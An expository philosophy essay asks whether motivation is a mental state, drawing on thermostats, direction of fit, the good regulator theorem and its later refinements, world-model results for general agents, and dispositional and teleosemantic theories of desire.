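# Modelling, regulation and whether motivation is a mental state

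## Representing the world and being moved to change it

Representing how the world is and acting to keep some part of it within bounds are different capacities. The difference bears on the old question of whether wanting is a state of the mind, like believing, or belongs to the living body that the mind serves. A wall thermostat is a good first case because it has a little of both capacities and is easy to inspect.

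In older thermostats, the sensor is a strip of two metals joined back to back. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends, and the bend tracks the temperature of the room. The dial sets the temperature the thermostat keeps by changing how far the strip has to move before it touches an electrical contact. The furnace lights when the room cools enough for the strip to touch the contact, and goes out when the room warms and the strip pulls away.

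If any part of a thermostat resembles a belief, the obvious candidate is the bend of its metal strip. The bend varies with the temperature around it, and it can be wrong, as when a thermostat above a radiator registers warmth in a cold house. The dial looks more like a desire. Its position doesn't change with the room's temperature, and turning it to 21 degrees in a freezing house is not a mistake. The switch, which turns the heating on and off, is more like a hand than a belief or a desire.

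John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, took this comparison further than most people would, partly, he admitted, to be provocative. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) described a thermostat that turns the heat off a degree above the set temperature, turns it on a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. He then offered a second description, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and wrote that it was not clear which description was better. The dial setting supplies a goal in the first description and a belief in the second. Several theories of desire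 depend on whether a goal can be redescribed as a belief in this way without losing anything.

McCarthy also described a time when the upstairs of his house became too hot. The downstairs controller had "tried" to shut off the flow of hot water and "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. Two other possible explanations were false: that the upstairs thermostat "believed" it was too cold up there, and that the furnace thermostat "believed" the water was too cold. The mental words help because they distinguish a false reading from a failed action, which needs a different repair. If someone cuts the wires between a thermostat and the furnace, the thermostat keeps its reading and its setting but controls nothing. McCarthy would still say that it knows whether the room is too cold, since saying so might help whoever has to fix it.

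Writers disagree about how seriously to take such talk. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described the intentional stance, a strategy of treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. He held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense, and he included the thermostat as a modest example of the things it works on. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett said that the thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer and "thinks" that closing the switch will bring this about, but that nobody needs the mental terms because a single mechanism explains everything it does. McCarthy himself agreed that one can study thermostats well without them. On either view, tracking a temperature and holding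 a room to one are separate roles, and one can point to the parts of a thermostat that play them.

*Modelling* means having internal states that represent how the world is or would be, and updating them on evidence. How much this requires is debatable. The online essay *Without models* gives a working definition of a model as any signals inside a control system that their designer meant to relate to each other as the corresponding properties outside do. A reader objected that "corresponding" can be interpreted broadly or narrowly, and used the thermostat as a test case. The thermostat's bent strip is a model with a single variable if the word is read generously, but only a gauge if it is read strictly.

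*Regulation* is acting so that some variable, inside or outside the system, stays within a range. The *set point* is the value or range to which the regulator holds that variable. For McCarthy's thermostat, it is the two-degree band around the number on the dial. A *need* is a condition that an organism must meet to survive or function, whether or not anything in the organism represents it. Sailors, for example, needed vitamin C for centuries before anybody had the idea of a vitamin. The thermostat has a set point but no needs, because a cold room does it no harm.

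*Motivation* is whatever starts, directs and sustains behaviour towards an outcome. This definition deliberately leaves open whether motivation is mental. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* explains that philosophers often use "desire" as a technical term for a motivational mental state. That usage makes desires mental by definition. Defined more neutrally, a *desire* is a state with a content (what its owner wants) that tends to move its owner to bring that content about.

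### Four things that people call motivation

People use "hunger" for a shortage of fuel in the body, for the gnawing feeling, and for wanting to eat. "Thirst" is ambiguous in the same way. So is "motivation", which also covers settled plans.

A person can have a bodily need without feeling it or acting on it. A patient under anaesthetic, for example, needs water, which a drip supplies, but feels no thirst and makes no move towards a glass. Doctors can still measure the need without asking the patient anything.

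When someone is thirsty, the felt urge is the dry mouth and the pull towards the tap. Urges come and go, and either an urge or a need can occur without the other. The smell of baking can make someone hungry an hour after a large lunch, and a person can become dangerously dehydrated without feeling thirsty.

A desire with a content is more exact than an urge needs to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She might be satisfied by having a cup without drinking it, by drinking one someday, or only by drinking one soon. If only the last would satisfy her, the content of her desire is that she drink a cup of tea in the near future. Most theories of desire likewise treat desires as aimed at states of affairs, even when everyday speech mentions only an object. Some philosophers disagree, partly because animals seem to want things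 without grasping propositions. The usual reply is that even when an owl wants a vole, there is a fact about what would satisfy it, most likely eating one soon.

A person may want a friend to recover from an illness. This desire is about somebody else's body, and her own body may lack nothing it needs. She may feel no pull towards anything for hours at a time, but she still wants her friend to get well while she is asleep or doing her accounts. Philosophers call this a standing desire, as opposed to an occurrent one, which is affecting her thought, feeling or action at the moment. If the friend recovers in another country and she never hears of it, what she wanted has happened, but she feels no relief.

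Needs and desires overlap enough that people confuse them. Dennett lists the basic desires we attribute to people on a first pass as survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. Most of these could also be listed as things a human animal needs. The friend's recovery is not on the list, and nobody could infer the desire for it from the wanter's blood chemistry.

The last state is a settled intention. A man can want to stay in bed and also want to get some work done. When he gets up, he may still want to be in bed, but that desire no longer decides what he does. An intention is the state that has settled what he will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of intention separates three forms: intending to do something in the future, acting with a further intention, and doing something intentionally. Wanting a friend to recover need not involve any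 of these. If nothing can be done to help, the desire leads to no intention. If something can be done, the desire may lead to an intention, such as driving her to the clinic on Thursday, and that intention can hold steady on Thursday morning even if the desire feels weaker and the road is icy.

### Belief, desire and the shopping list

The best-known account of how these states produce action derives from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who called reason the "slave of the passions". On this account, an action needs both a belief and a desire, and neither entails the other, so knowing everything someone believes does not tell you what she wants. For example, one of two equally thirsty people may not drink from a stream because she believes the water is foul. People who agree entirely about the stream may also act differently, because only some of them want water.

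Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, splits the position into two claims. The first is that action requires a desire, and requires no other mental state except a means-end belief (a belief about how to get what is desired). The second is that reasoning can change a desire, as its conclusion, only if a desire was already among its premises. The second claim separates belief from desire more strongly, because it implies that reasoning from facts alone, however many, cannot produce a new desire.

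Not everybody accepts this. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, contrasts Hume with Kant, who thought that the bare judgement that an act is morally right could move a person to do it. The essay *Moral Motivation*, also hostile to Hume, suggests that the Humean view looks so plausible because most beliefs don't by themselves favour any action. If you are standing in a railway station and believe that the train for the airport is about to leave, that belief alone doesn't favour boarding or staying off, since it leaves open whether getting to the airport would be good or bad. But a person who wants to do something may also judge that it would be unjust, and refrain. The essay claims that, at least sometimes, the judgement itself stops her. In the ordinary sense of "desire", she has acted against what she wanted. A Humean can answer that she must have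 had some further desire, perhaps to be just, and the dispute is then about how widely to use the word.

Philosophers often illustrate the contrast between belief and desire with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down whatever he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. If the shopper's list has butter on it and he has picked up margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to correct the list instead. If the detective has written "butter" when the man picked up margarine, the mistake is in the record. According to Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, the detective repairs a mismatch by altering his list, while the shopper alters the contents of the basket.

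This is called *direction of fit*. A belief should change to match the world, whereas the world should change to match a desire. The two lists could contain the same words, so the difference lies in what each list is for. By the same standard, the thermostat's strip is like the detective's list and its dial is like the shopper's. If the room is at 15 degrees, a strip that reads 21 is faulty, but a dial set to 21 turns the furnace on.

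The comparison is easy to grasp but hard to turn into a theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records no consensus on what it literally means. On one proposal, beliefs *ought* to conform to the world, and the world ought to conform to desires. On another, the world tends to cause true beliefs, and desires tend to cause changes in the world that fulfil them. A thermostat easily meets the causal version. The "ought" version is harder to apply, because any sense in which the room ought to be at 21 degrees seems to come from the householder.

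### The argument about where motivation belongs

Research on artificial agents has its own terms for some of these roles. A *reward* is a signal that scores outcomes and drives learning, such as a point each time a robot reaches its charger. A *value function* is a learned estimate of how much future reward a situation or an action will bring, so a corridor leading to the charger also comes to score well. A *world model* is the part of a system that predicts what will happen, including what would follow from its own actions.

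With the vocabulary in place, here is an argument that some thinkers find natural:

1. The mind is what models.
2. Regulation is distinct from modelling.
3. Motivation is a part of regulation.
4. So motivation is a state of the organism and not of the mind.

Thirst is a simple example. An animal's body loses water and has to keep the amount within limits. Thirst moves the animal to drink, so it seems to be part of the mechanism that regulates water, much as the switch is part of a thermostat. The animal's representation of where the river lies, by contrast, is a model. If having a mind consists in having such models, thirst is not part of the mind, and the mind's contribution is to guide the thirsty animal to water.

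The argument is a reconstruction from work in the philosophy of desire, cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), neuroscience, theoretical biology and AI. People who hold one of its premises often reject another. The first premise is a *mark of the mental*, a proposed test for whether a state belongs to a mind, and there are rival tests. Humeans hold something close to the second when they separate desire from belief, but they don't draw the conclusion. Sinhababu, for example, counts a desire among the *mental* states that action requires.

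Some philosophers also use wording that sounds like the conclusion but mean something different by it. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson treat desires as states of the whole organism rather than as components in a causal network inside the head. They think a creature has a desire if it behaves in enough of the ways that make it reasonable to interpret it as having one. They still count desires as mental states, which they attribute to the whole organism.

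The conclusion challenges the usual starting point, since philosophers commonly introduce desire as a state of mind and then ask what kind of state it is. It also affects what we should expect of minds unlike ours. McCarthy thought that intellectual structure depends largely on the problems a thinker has to solve, so a Martian or a machine facing our problems would need structures like ours. He thought human motives had many accidental features, which a Martian might lack and engineers would not be inclined to build in. His claim is weaker than the numbered argument, because he was willing to ascribe goals to machines, even to a thermostat. If the numbered argument holds, a perfect modeller need not want anything. It could predict to the minute when a dehydrated body would fail. It could also know that there was a glass of water on the table and what would happen if someone drank it, but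 none of this knowledge would move it to reach for the glass or call for help.

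## Whether regulating something requires modelling it

The opposite of a perfect modeller that wants nothing is a regulator that keeps something within bounds and represents nothing. If such regulators exist, they would support the second premise of the numbered argument, because they regulate without modelling. The best-known case against them is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), a short paper by Roger Conant, an engineer, and W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics. Conant and Ashby claimed to have proved that making a model is a necessary part of regulating well. They also concluded that the brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently for its owner's survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

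People still accept that regulation needs internal models, though the theorem's proof supports a much weaker claim. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, grants "entirely" that regulation needs them, even though it rejects an argument from the theorem to machine consciousness.

### Conant and Ashby's theorem

Conant and Ashby give the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The *system* is all the dynamics of the bird and gun outside the hunter's brain, and the *regulator* is what goes on inside his brain. Disturbances, such as the wind and the angle of the bird's flight, affect the system. The state of the system and the regulator's response together determine the *outcome*, a hit or a miss.

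Conant and Ashby begin with a natural definition, that regulation is good when the outcome always falls within a set of good outcomes. Their theorem uses a different standard, that regulation succeeds when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. If each outcome z has probability p(z), the entropy is H = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z). It is 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely, and 0 bits when the same thing always happens. This standard doesn't depend on which outcome anyone wants, so a hunter who always misses scores as well as one who always hits.

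Suppose cold and mild days are equally common, and a school caretaker decides each morning whether to heat the hall. The hall is comfortable if he heats it on a cold day or leaves it unheated on a mild day, and stuffy if he heats it on a mild day. He always heats it when it is cold, but tosses a coin when it is mild. The hall is then stuffy on a quarter of days, and the entropy of its condition is −(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25), or about 0.81 bits. If he never heated it on mild days, the hall would be comfortable every day and the entropy would be 0 bits.

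The main step of the proof is a lemma that all the responses an optimal regulator might give to any one state lead to the same outcome. Suppose two possible responses to the same state led to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the overall probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. For example, if the caretaker heats the hall on only a quarter of mild days, it is stuffy on an eighth of all days and the entropy drops to 0.54 bits. He can keep lowering the entropy in this way until he no longer chooses at random.

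Some harmless randomness may remain. If the hall has two heaters and either will do on a cold day, the caretaker can choose between them at random without affecting the outcome. Conant and Ashby regard this as needless complexity, and remove it by picking one response for each state. So the theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state, meaning that each state has exactly one response. But a regulator can meet this condition without being optimal. A caretaker who heats the hall every day always gives the same response to the same state, but the hall is stuffy half the time and the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit, which is worse than if he chose between the heaters at random on cold days only.

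### Why the theorem is weaker than its title

Conant and Ashby note that some optimal regulators, the needlessly complex ones, are not models in their sense, which contradicts the "every" in their title. A bigger problem is that their sense of "model" requires very little. If the hall is insulated so well that it is comfortable in any weather with the heater off, the best caretaker never touches the switch. His response is still a function of the weather, although a constant one, so he counts as a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models* and conclude that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence that an agent has a model of its environment.

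The proof also assumes that the regulator has direct access to the state of the system. The caretaker's response depends directly on whether the day is cold, so he doesn't have to work that out from clouds or forecasts. A strip of two metals outside the window, wired to the heater, could produce the same function from weather to heating.

Conant and Ashby do describe a kind of regulation for which information about the world is more useful. A thermostat corrects errors, so the room has to cool before the furnace lights, and some variation always remains. A similar mechanism in a cow's brain makes its body generate heat when its blood cools. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its temperature rises without falling first, because its skin detects the cold and its body responds before its blood cools. Regulation of this kind can in principle be perfect. The cow need not be predicting anything,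 since a fixed reflex from skin to muscle could have the same effect.

### What would force a regulator to have a model

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) thought the title and summary of the original paper on the theorem might be the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. He looked for conditions under which a regulator really would have to build a model.

His first changes are modest. The regulator receives evidence about the state instead of the state itself, and it maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probability) instead of minimising entropy. The best response then depends only on the posterior (the probabilities of the possible states given the evidence), so two forecasts that imply the same chance of frost call for the same response. But this shows only that the regulator behaves as if it worked out the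 chance of frost first, since it might set the switch directly from the forecast.

More importantly, the information now arrives in two stages. The regulator receives some evidence, stores part of it, and only later learns which problem it has to solve. Because storage uses resources, the regulator keeps as little as it can without making its decisions worse.

Suppose the caretaker reads the forecast in the evening and leaves a note for a colleague on the morning shift. If the colleague only ever decides whether to light the boiler, the note can say "light it". But perhaps the headteacher rings each morning with one of many possible questions. Gritting the playground may be worthwhile if the chance of frost is above 10 per cent, and draining an outdoor pipe only if it is above 60. No instruction written in advance can cover every such question, so a note that covers them all has to give the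 chance of frost.

Wentworth's proof follows the same reasoning. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same posterior, they pose the same problems, so a regulator that stores as little as possible stores the same thing for both. If their posteriors differ, and some later question has a different best answer under each, the regulator has to store different things. What it stores therefore corresponds one to one with the posterior and differs from it only in encoding.

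The result applies only when decisions are optimal, information arrives in stages, storage is penalised, and the later problems vary enough. It doesn't cover a thermostat, which has a single problem. Few real regulators are optimal or store the bare minimum, so for them the result is at most a guide to which pressures favour a model. The note also doesn't specify a goal. It gives the chance of frost, which would be equally useful to someone who wanted to protect the pipe and someone who wanted it to burst.

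Control engineers have an older and stricter result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham set out in 1976. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) explains that, under this principle, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates a class of disturbances to cancel them perfectly. The classical version applies to linear systems whose dynamics don't change over time.

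The copy of the disturbance can be very simple. Suppose a car needs 10 extra units of thrust to hold its speed on a long hill, and its cruise control adds 5 units for every kilometre per hour that the car is too slow. The car settles at 2 km/h below the set speed, because without that shortfall there would be no extra thrust. A better controller keeps adding thrust while any shortfall remains, and ends up holding exactly 10 extra units with no error. It now stores a quantity equal to the pull of the hill. This copies the disturbance only in the sense that the pull is constant and the stored quantity also stays constant until a new error changes it. To cancel regular waves, a ship's stabiliser would need an internal oscillation at the frequency of the waves.

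The stored thrust is a better candidate for a model than Conant and Ashby's function, since it matches something outside the controller and the controller updates it in response to errors. But the principle covers only perfect cancellation, and the first cruise control, which stores nothing, still keeps the car within 2 km/h of the right speed on that hill. Extending the principle to nonlinear systems also takes further assumptions.

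Ruffini's version is not restricted to linear systems or perfect control. He measures regulation by how much it shortens the shortest computer program that could reproduce the record of outcomes. A flat temperature record, for example, needs a shorter program than a wildly varying one. Suppose the regulator shortens the program by Δ bits. If simpler pairs of world and regulator are more likely to begin with, a pair that shares fewer than Δ bits of information is unlikely to have produced the record. Each bit short of Δ roughly halves the upper limit on the pair's probability, so being ten bits short lowers the limit about a thousandfold. But sharing information is a weak relation, since a key shares information with its lock and has no states that change in response to evidence.

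### Governors, vehicles and bacteria

James Watt's governor kept steam engines running at a nearly steady speed. The engine turned a spindle with two weighted arms. As the engine sped up, the arms swung outwards and a linkage narrowed the steam valve. As it slowed, the arms dropped and the valve opened. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the device famous among cognitive scientists in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). He compared it with an imaginary governor that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Watt's governor works without this sequence of steps. Van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms doesn't represent the engine's speed, because each continuously changes the other, which is a closer relation than representation.

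William Bechtel, another philosopher, replied that the angle does represent the speed, because it varies with the speed and controls the valve for that reason. If he is right, the governor contains a gauge, like the thermostat's strip. But no part of it represents what the speed would be if the valve moved or the load doubled. The governor also doesn't meet the standard of the internal model principle, because the engine settles at a slightly lower speed under a heavier load, like the car with the first cruise control.

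In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a series of toy vehicles. One has a light sensor at each front corner and a motor for each back wheel, and each sensor slows the motor on its own side. A lamp to the right slows the right wheel more than the left, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp and comes to rest nearby. If someone moves the lamp, the vehicle follows. Braitenberg playfully called this behaviour love. But the vehicle stores no record of where the lamp is, and if the lamp goes out, it drives away.

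The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. It compares the present concentration of a chemical with the concentration a few seconds ago. When the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so its runs towards higher concentrations last longer and it drifts towards the source without needing a map.

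The bacterium does need a short memory. Chemical tags on its receptors build up or fall away as the background concentration changes, which returns its tumbling to the usual rate once the concentration is steady. Yi, Huang, Simon and Doyle argued in 2000 that this works like the second cruise control, which keeps correcting until no error remains. So the bacterium has an internal stand-in for the background concentration, which makes it a less clear counterexample than the governor. But it has nothing that represents where the food is or what it would find if it swam somewhere else.

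### Reading beliefs off a regulator

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that every good regulator has a model, while accepting that creatures like Braitenberg's seem to manage without one. They reconcile the two by counting a regulator as having a model if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as sensor readings come in.

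Their agent has a set of internal states. Its current state determines its action, and its current state and sensor reading together determine its next state. The environment also has states, and it responds to each action by moving to a new state and producing a sensor reading. Time runs in steps, and nothing is random. The agent and the environment form a coupled system, whose condition at any moment is the pair of their current states.

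The observer marks some of these pairs as the *good set*. For a thermostat, it might contain every pair in which the room is comfortable, and for an animal, every pair in which the animal's temperature is healthy. A pair in the good set can still lead to one outside it, so Virgo and colleagues also define a *regulating set*. This is a non-empty subset of the good set that is forward-closed, which means that every pair in it leads to a pair that is also in it. If there is a regulating set, the agent counts as a good regulator, because a system that starts in the regulating set will never leave the good set.

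Suppose a thermostat is either on or off. The room warms by one degree per step when the thermostat is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. After each temperature change, the thermostat switches on if the room is at 19 degrees or below and off if the room is at 21 or above. At 20 degrees, the thermostat stays as it is. The observer decides that 19 to 21 degrees is good, so the good set contains six pairs of thermostat state and room temperature.

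| Thermostat now | Room now | Room next | Thermostat next |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19 | 20 | on |
| on | 20 | 21 | off |
| off | 21 | 20 | off |
| off | 20 | 19 | on |
| on | 21 | 22 | off |
| off | 19 | 18 | on |

The first four pairs lead round in a circle, so they form a regulating set. The last two leave the good set at once.

The observer finds the thermostat's "beliefs" by checking which temperatures go with each of its states in the regulating set. When the thermostat is on, the room is at 19 or 20, so the observer interprets it as believing that. When it is off, it "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knows that the room is at 19 or 20, and then heats it by a degree, can infer that it is now at 20 or 21. If the sensor then registers 21 or above, the room must be at 21. The thermostat switches off, and its belief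 becomes "20 or 21", which includes the right answer. This is less precise, but under the definition an agent may forget things, provided that it doesn't rule out anything the evidence leaves open.

The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator, for a given good set and regulating set, exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way and everything it "believes" possible would satisfy its goal. The goal has its own map, which gives the satisfactory environmental states for each state of the agent. Beliefs must change consistently with actions and readings, but Virgo and colleagues place no such condition on the goal. This is close to a mathematical form of direction of fit, because evidence constrains the beliefs but not the goal.

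An observer can attribute beliefs of this kind to even very simple objects. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has a single state, no sensors and nothing to decide. Suppose that the door is open or shut and the weather is calm or gusty, and that a wedged door stays open in either weather. If the observer wants the door open, the regulating set contains both situations in which the door is open. The doorstop then always "believes" that the door is open and the weather is calm or gusty. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and see no need to take it seriously. At the other extreme they put a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change with every clue. Braitenberg's vehicles fall in between.

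The thermostat's beliefs also depend on the goal the observer chose. If the observer instead counts anything from 18 to 22 degrees as good, the largest regulating set grows to eight pairs. The thermostat now "believes" that the room is from 18 to 21 degrees when it is on, and from 19 to 22 when it is off. The beliefs are vaguer because the observer's goal is looser, although the thermostat and the room are the same. If the good range is 25 to 30, there is no regulating set, so the theorem attributes no beliefs to the thermostat.

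The formalism can be used to attribute beliefs only after somebody has stipulated a goal. For a robot, the goal might come from its designer's specification, and for an organism, from a biologist's hypothesis about its evolution. The same movements may fit several goals. *E. coli* swims towards food, but also towards some chemicals it cannot feed on, as the biochemist Julius Adler showed in the 1960s, because they fit the same receptors as useful ones. One observer could say its goal is to be near food, and another could say it is to be near whatever binds to those receptors. Virgo and colleagues suggest that defining the good set as all the states in which the organism still exists might remove the observer's choice, but they leave that to future work. As it stands, their theorem takes a goal as an input, so it cannot explain where the goal comes from.

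### Agents that succeed at many goals

Richens and colleagues asked what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals. Their agent receives a goal and the history so far, and responds with an action. Its environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state. It can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action will lead from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

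The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1−δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate. A world model here is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give the agent different goals can work out such estimates from its choices.

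Suppose a door opens on 30 per cent of pushes, and an ideal agent has the goal of pushing it ten times. The agent must first step left or right. If it steps left, it succeeds only if the door opens at most twice; if it steps right, it succeeds only if the door opens more than twice. The door has about a 62 per cent chance of opening more than twice, so the agent steps right. With a limit of three instead of two, the door has about a 65 per cent chance of staying within the limit, so the agent steps left. The limit at which the agent switches shows that the door opens about three times in ten. More pushes make this estimate more precise.

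For an imperfect agent, the error in estimating a probability p is at most √(2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ))). If an agent achieves 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals up to depth 101, the estimate for the door is within about 0.07 of the truth. The error limit is slightly lower for an agent that achieves only 10 per cent of the best possible rate, but on goals up to depth 1,001. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have learned a lot about its environment if it sometimes succeeds at very long tasks.

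The result does not hold for agents whose goals all concern the next step. Richens and colleagues show that the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, place no useful limits on the probabilities. The agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely any action is to work. A thermostat is similar, since it has to turn the heating on when the room is cold, however fast the room warms.

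They also tested a version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The average error was still low, and it shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

The theorem shows that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) contains enough information to reconstruct a model. Richens and colleagues add that it does not show that the agent uses a model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. So the theorem does not show that there are separate internal states that represent the world, although its criterion for having a model is much harder to satisfy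 than Conant and Ashby's.

The theorem is also limited by its assumption that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random, if the failure rate is below one half. The extension relies on goals with no time limit, which an agent can pursue by wandering at random after a well-chosen first step. Cifuentes warns that the extension might fail if agents were penalised for slowness. It also requires goals about the real state of the world. If the goals concern only the agent's own observations, an optimal agent may not need to know the world at all. In the extreme case where every state looks the same to the agent, the hidden probabilities make no difference to what it should do. So a regulator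 that only has to keep its own readings within range can sometimes need less knowledge than one that must bring about particular conditions outside itself.

### How far the second premise survives

The second premise is true if it means only that something can regulate without a rich model. The governor does so, and the result about next-step goals helps to explain why, since a system with one short-range task can have the right response built in. An animal that always drinks from the same pool might likewise manage with a few fixed reactions. But regulation may also require a model, so the premise is false if it means that regulation never does. An animal that has to find water in a drought, by routes it has never taken and past predators that move about, has to succeed at many long tasks. Its situation is much closer to the conditions under which Wentworth, and Richens and colleagues, derive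 a model, although real animals are neither optimal nor fully informed.

Even where regulation needs a model, the model doesn't determine the goal. The same knowledge of a building could help one person heat it and another freeze it. Richens and colleagues compare their method, which recovers a model from a policy and its goals, with two older procedures. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model. In their set-up the goal comes from outside the system, so their result doesn't explain how a trained system might come to have a goal of its own.

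This keeps modelling and regulation apart as roles, but it weakens the numbered argument's step from premises to conclusion. If flexible regulation works partly through models, then placing motivation within regulation doesn't place it outside the mind, even on the view that the mind is what models. The thirst of the animal in the drought may operate through the same states that represent the river and the lions. The neuroscientist Anil Seth would go further. In *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* (2015), he draws on active inference, a theory on which agents act to make their own predictions come true, and treats perception as a consequence of a more basic need to keep the body under control. If he is right, an animal's models exist for the sake of regulation, and separating the mind from regulation would divide a single process.

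## What kind of state a desire is

If an animal's thirst works through the same states that represent the river and the lions, it might add a further representation with its own content, or only a tendency to act on the existing ones. Four accounts of desire disagree about what thirst adds, and about whether a bare set point, like the 21 degrees on a thermostat's dial, is already a desire. If it is, everything that regulates also wants something; otherwise, showing that a system regulates doesn't show that it wants anything.

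### A disposition to act

In the *Introduction* to *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) call the view that desires are essentially states that motivate the main dogma of their subject. Robert Stalnaker proposed a precise version in 1984, on which to desire p is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring p about if one's beliefs were true.

On the motivational theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A man who wants to catch the 9.15 and believes that it leaves from platform 2 will go to platform 2. If it leaves from platform 5, he misses it, but he did what would have put him on the train if he had been right. Without the clause about beliefs, any tendency to cause something would count as a desire for it, so a woman who tends to stutter would want to stutter. *Defending the motivational theory of desire*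 (Pineda-Oliva, 2021) widens the clause to include perceptions and memories, which makes it easier to apply to a dog.

Michael Smith explained direction of fit in similar terms in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). He suggested that a belief that p tends to disappear when the person who holds it perceives that p is false, whereas a desire that p tends to persist and to dispose the person to make p true. For example, a bride who sees rain stops believing that the day is dry, but she still wants it to be dry and rings round for a marquee.

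This account easily explains why desires move people and why they often don't. A person can have a standing desire without acting on it, just as salt is soluble even in a dry jar. People also want things they can't bring about, such as cooler weather. Pineda-Oliva thinks that someone who wants cooler weather still has the right disposition, provided that she would try to cool the air if she came to believe she could.

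But some dispositions don't look like desires. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, although he has no interest in hearing anything and sees nothing good in a radio being on. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and the thought makes him so nervous that he serves that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, even though he very much wants to avoid one.

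A defender could accept that the first man has a pointless desire about radios. The best reply about the tennis player is that a real desire would be more general. Someone who wanted to double fault would also be disposed to hit the ball into the net, or to use any other method he thought would work, but the nervous player isn't.

On Stalnaker's definition, a desire's content is whatever its owner's behaviour would achieve if her beliefs were true, so a desire doesn't have to be a representation. A thermostat fits the definition if its reading counts as a belief. When it hangs above a radiator, it reads too high and keeps the furnace off in a cold house, which would hold the house at 21 degrees if the reading were true. But it fails the stricter test that excludes the tennis player, because it has only one way to control the temperature and no beliefs about what other ways would do.

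### An inner instruction

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) regards desires as directive representations. A representation is directive if its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it so that they produce what it represents. A blueprint, for example, represents a house that doesn't exist yet, and its purpose is to guide the builders in making it.

She uses "function" to mean, roughly, what earlier things of a type did that explains why the type still exists. A thing may seldom perform its function. The eyeblink reflex usually goes off when nothing threatens the eye, but we have it because it sometimes keeps grit out. Likewise, most desires may go unsatisfied, and nobody will ever satisfy the desire to square the circle.

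A desire that nobody has had before can get a function from the mechanism that formed it. When a chameleon matches a background that no chameleon has sat on before, its new colour still has the function of hiding it, because the colour-changing mechanism is for hiding chameleons. In the same way, Millikan says, even a desire to climb Mount Everest backward can have a function.

This account can handle Stampe's tennis player, whose belief about the serve causes a double fault, because causing double faults isn't the belief's function. The account's main difficulty is that it makes desires depend on history. Suppose lightning in a swamp assembled an exact copy of a thirsty woman. The copy would reach for a glass of water just as she does, but according to the account it would have no desires, because nothing about it has a past that could give it a function. Some defenders accept this, but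 most other people think it is a good reason to doubt the account.

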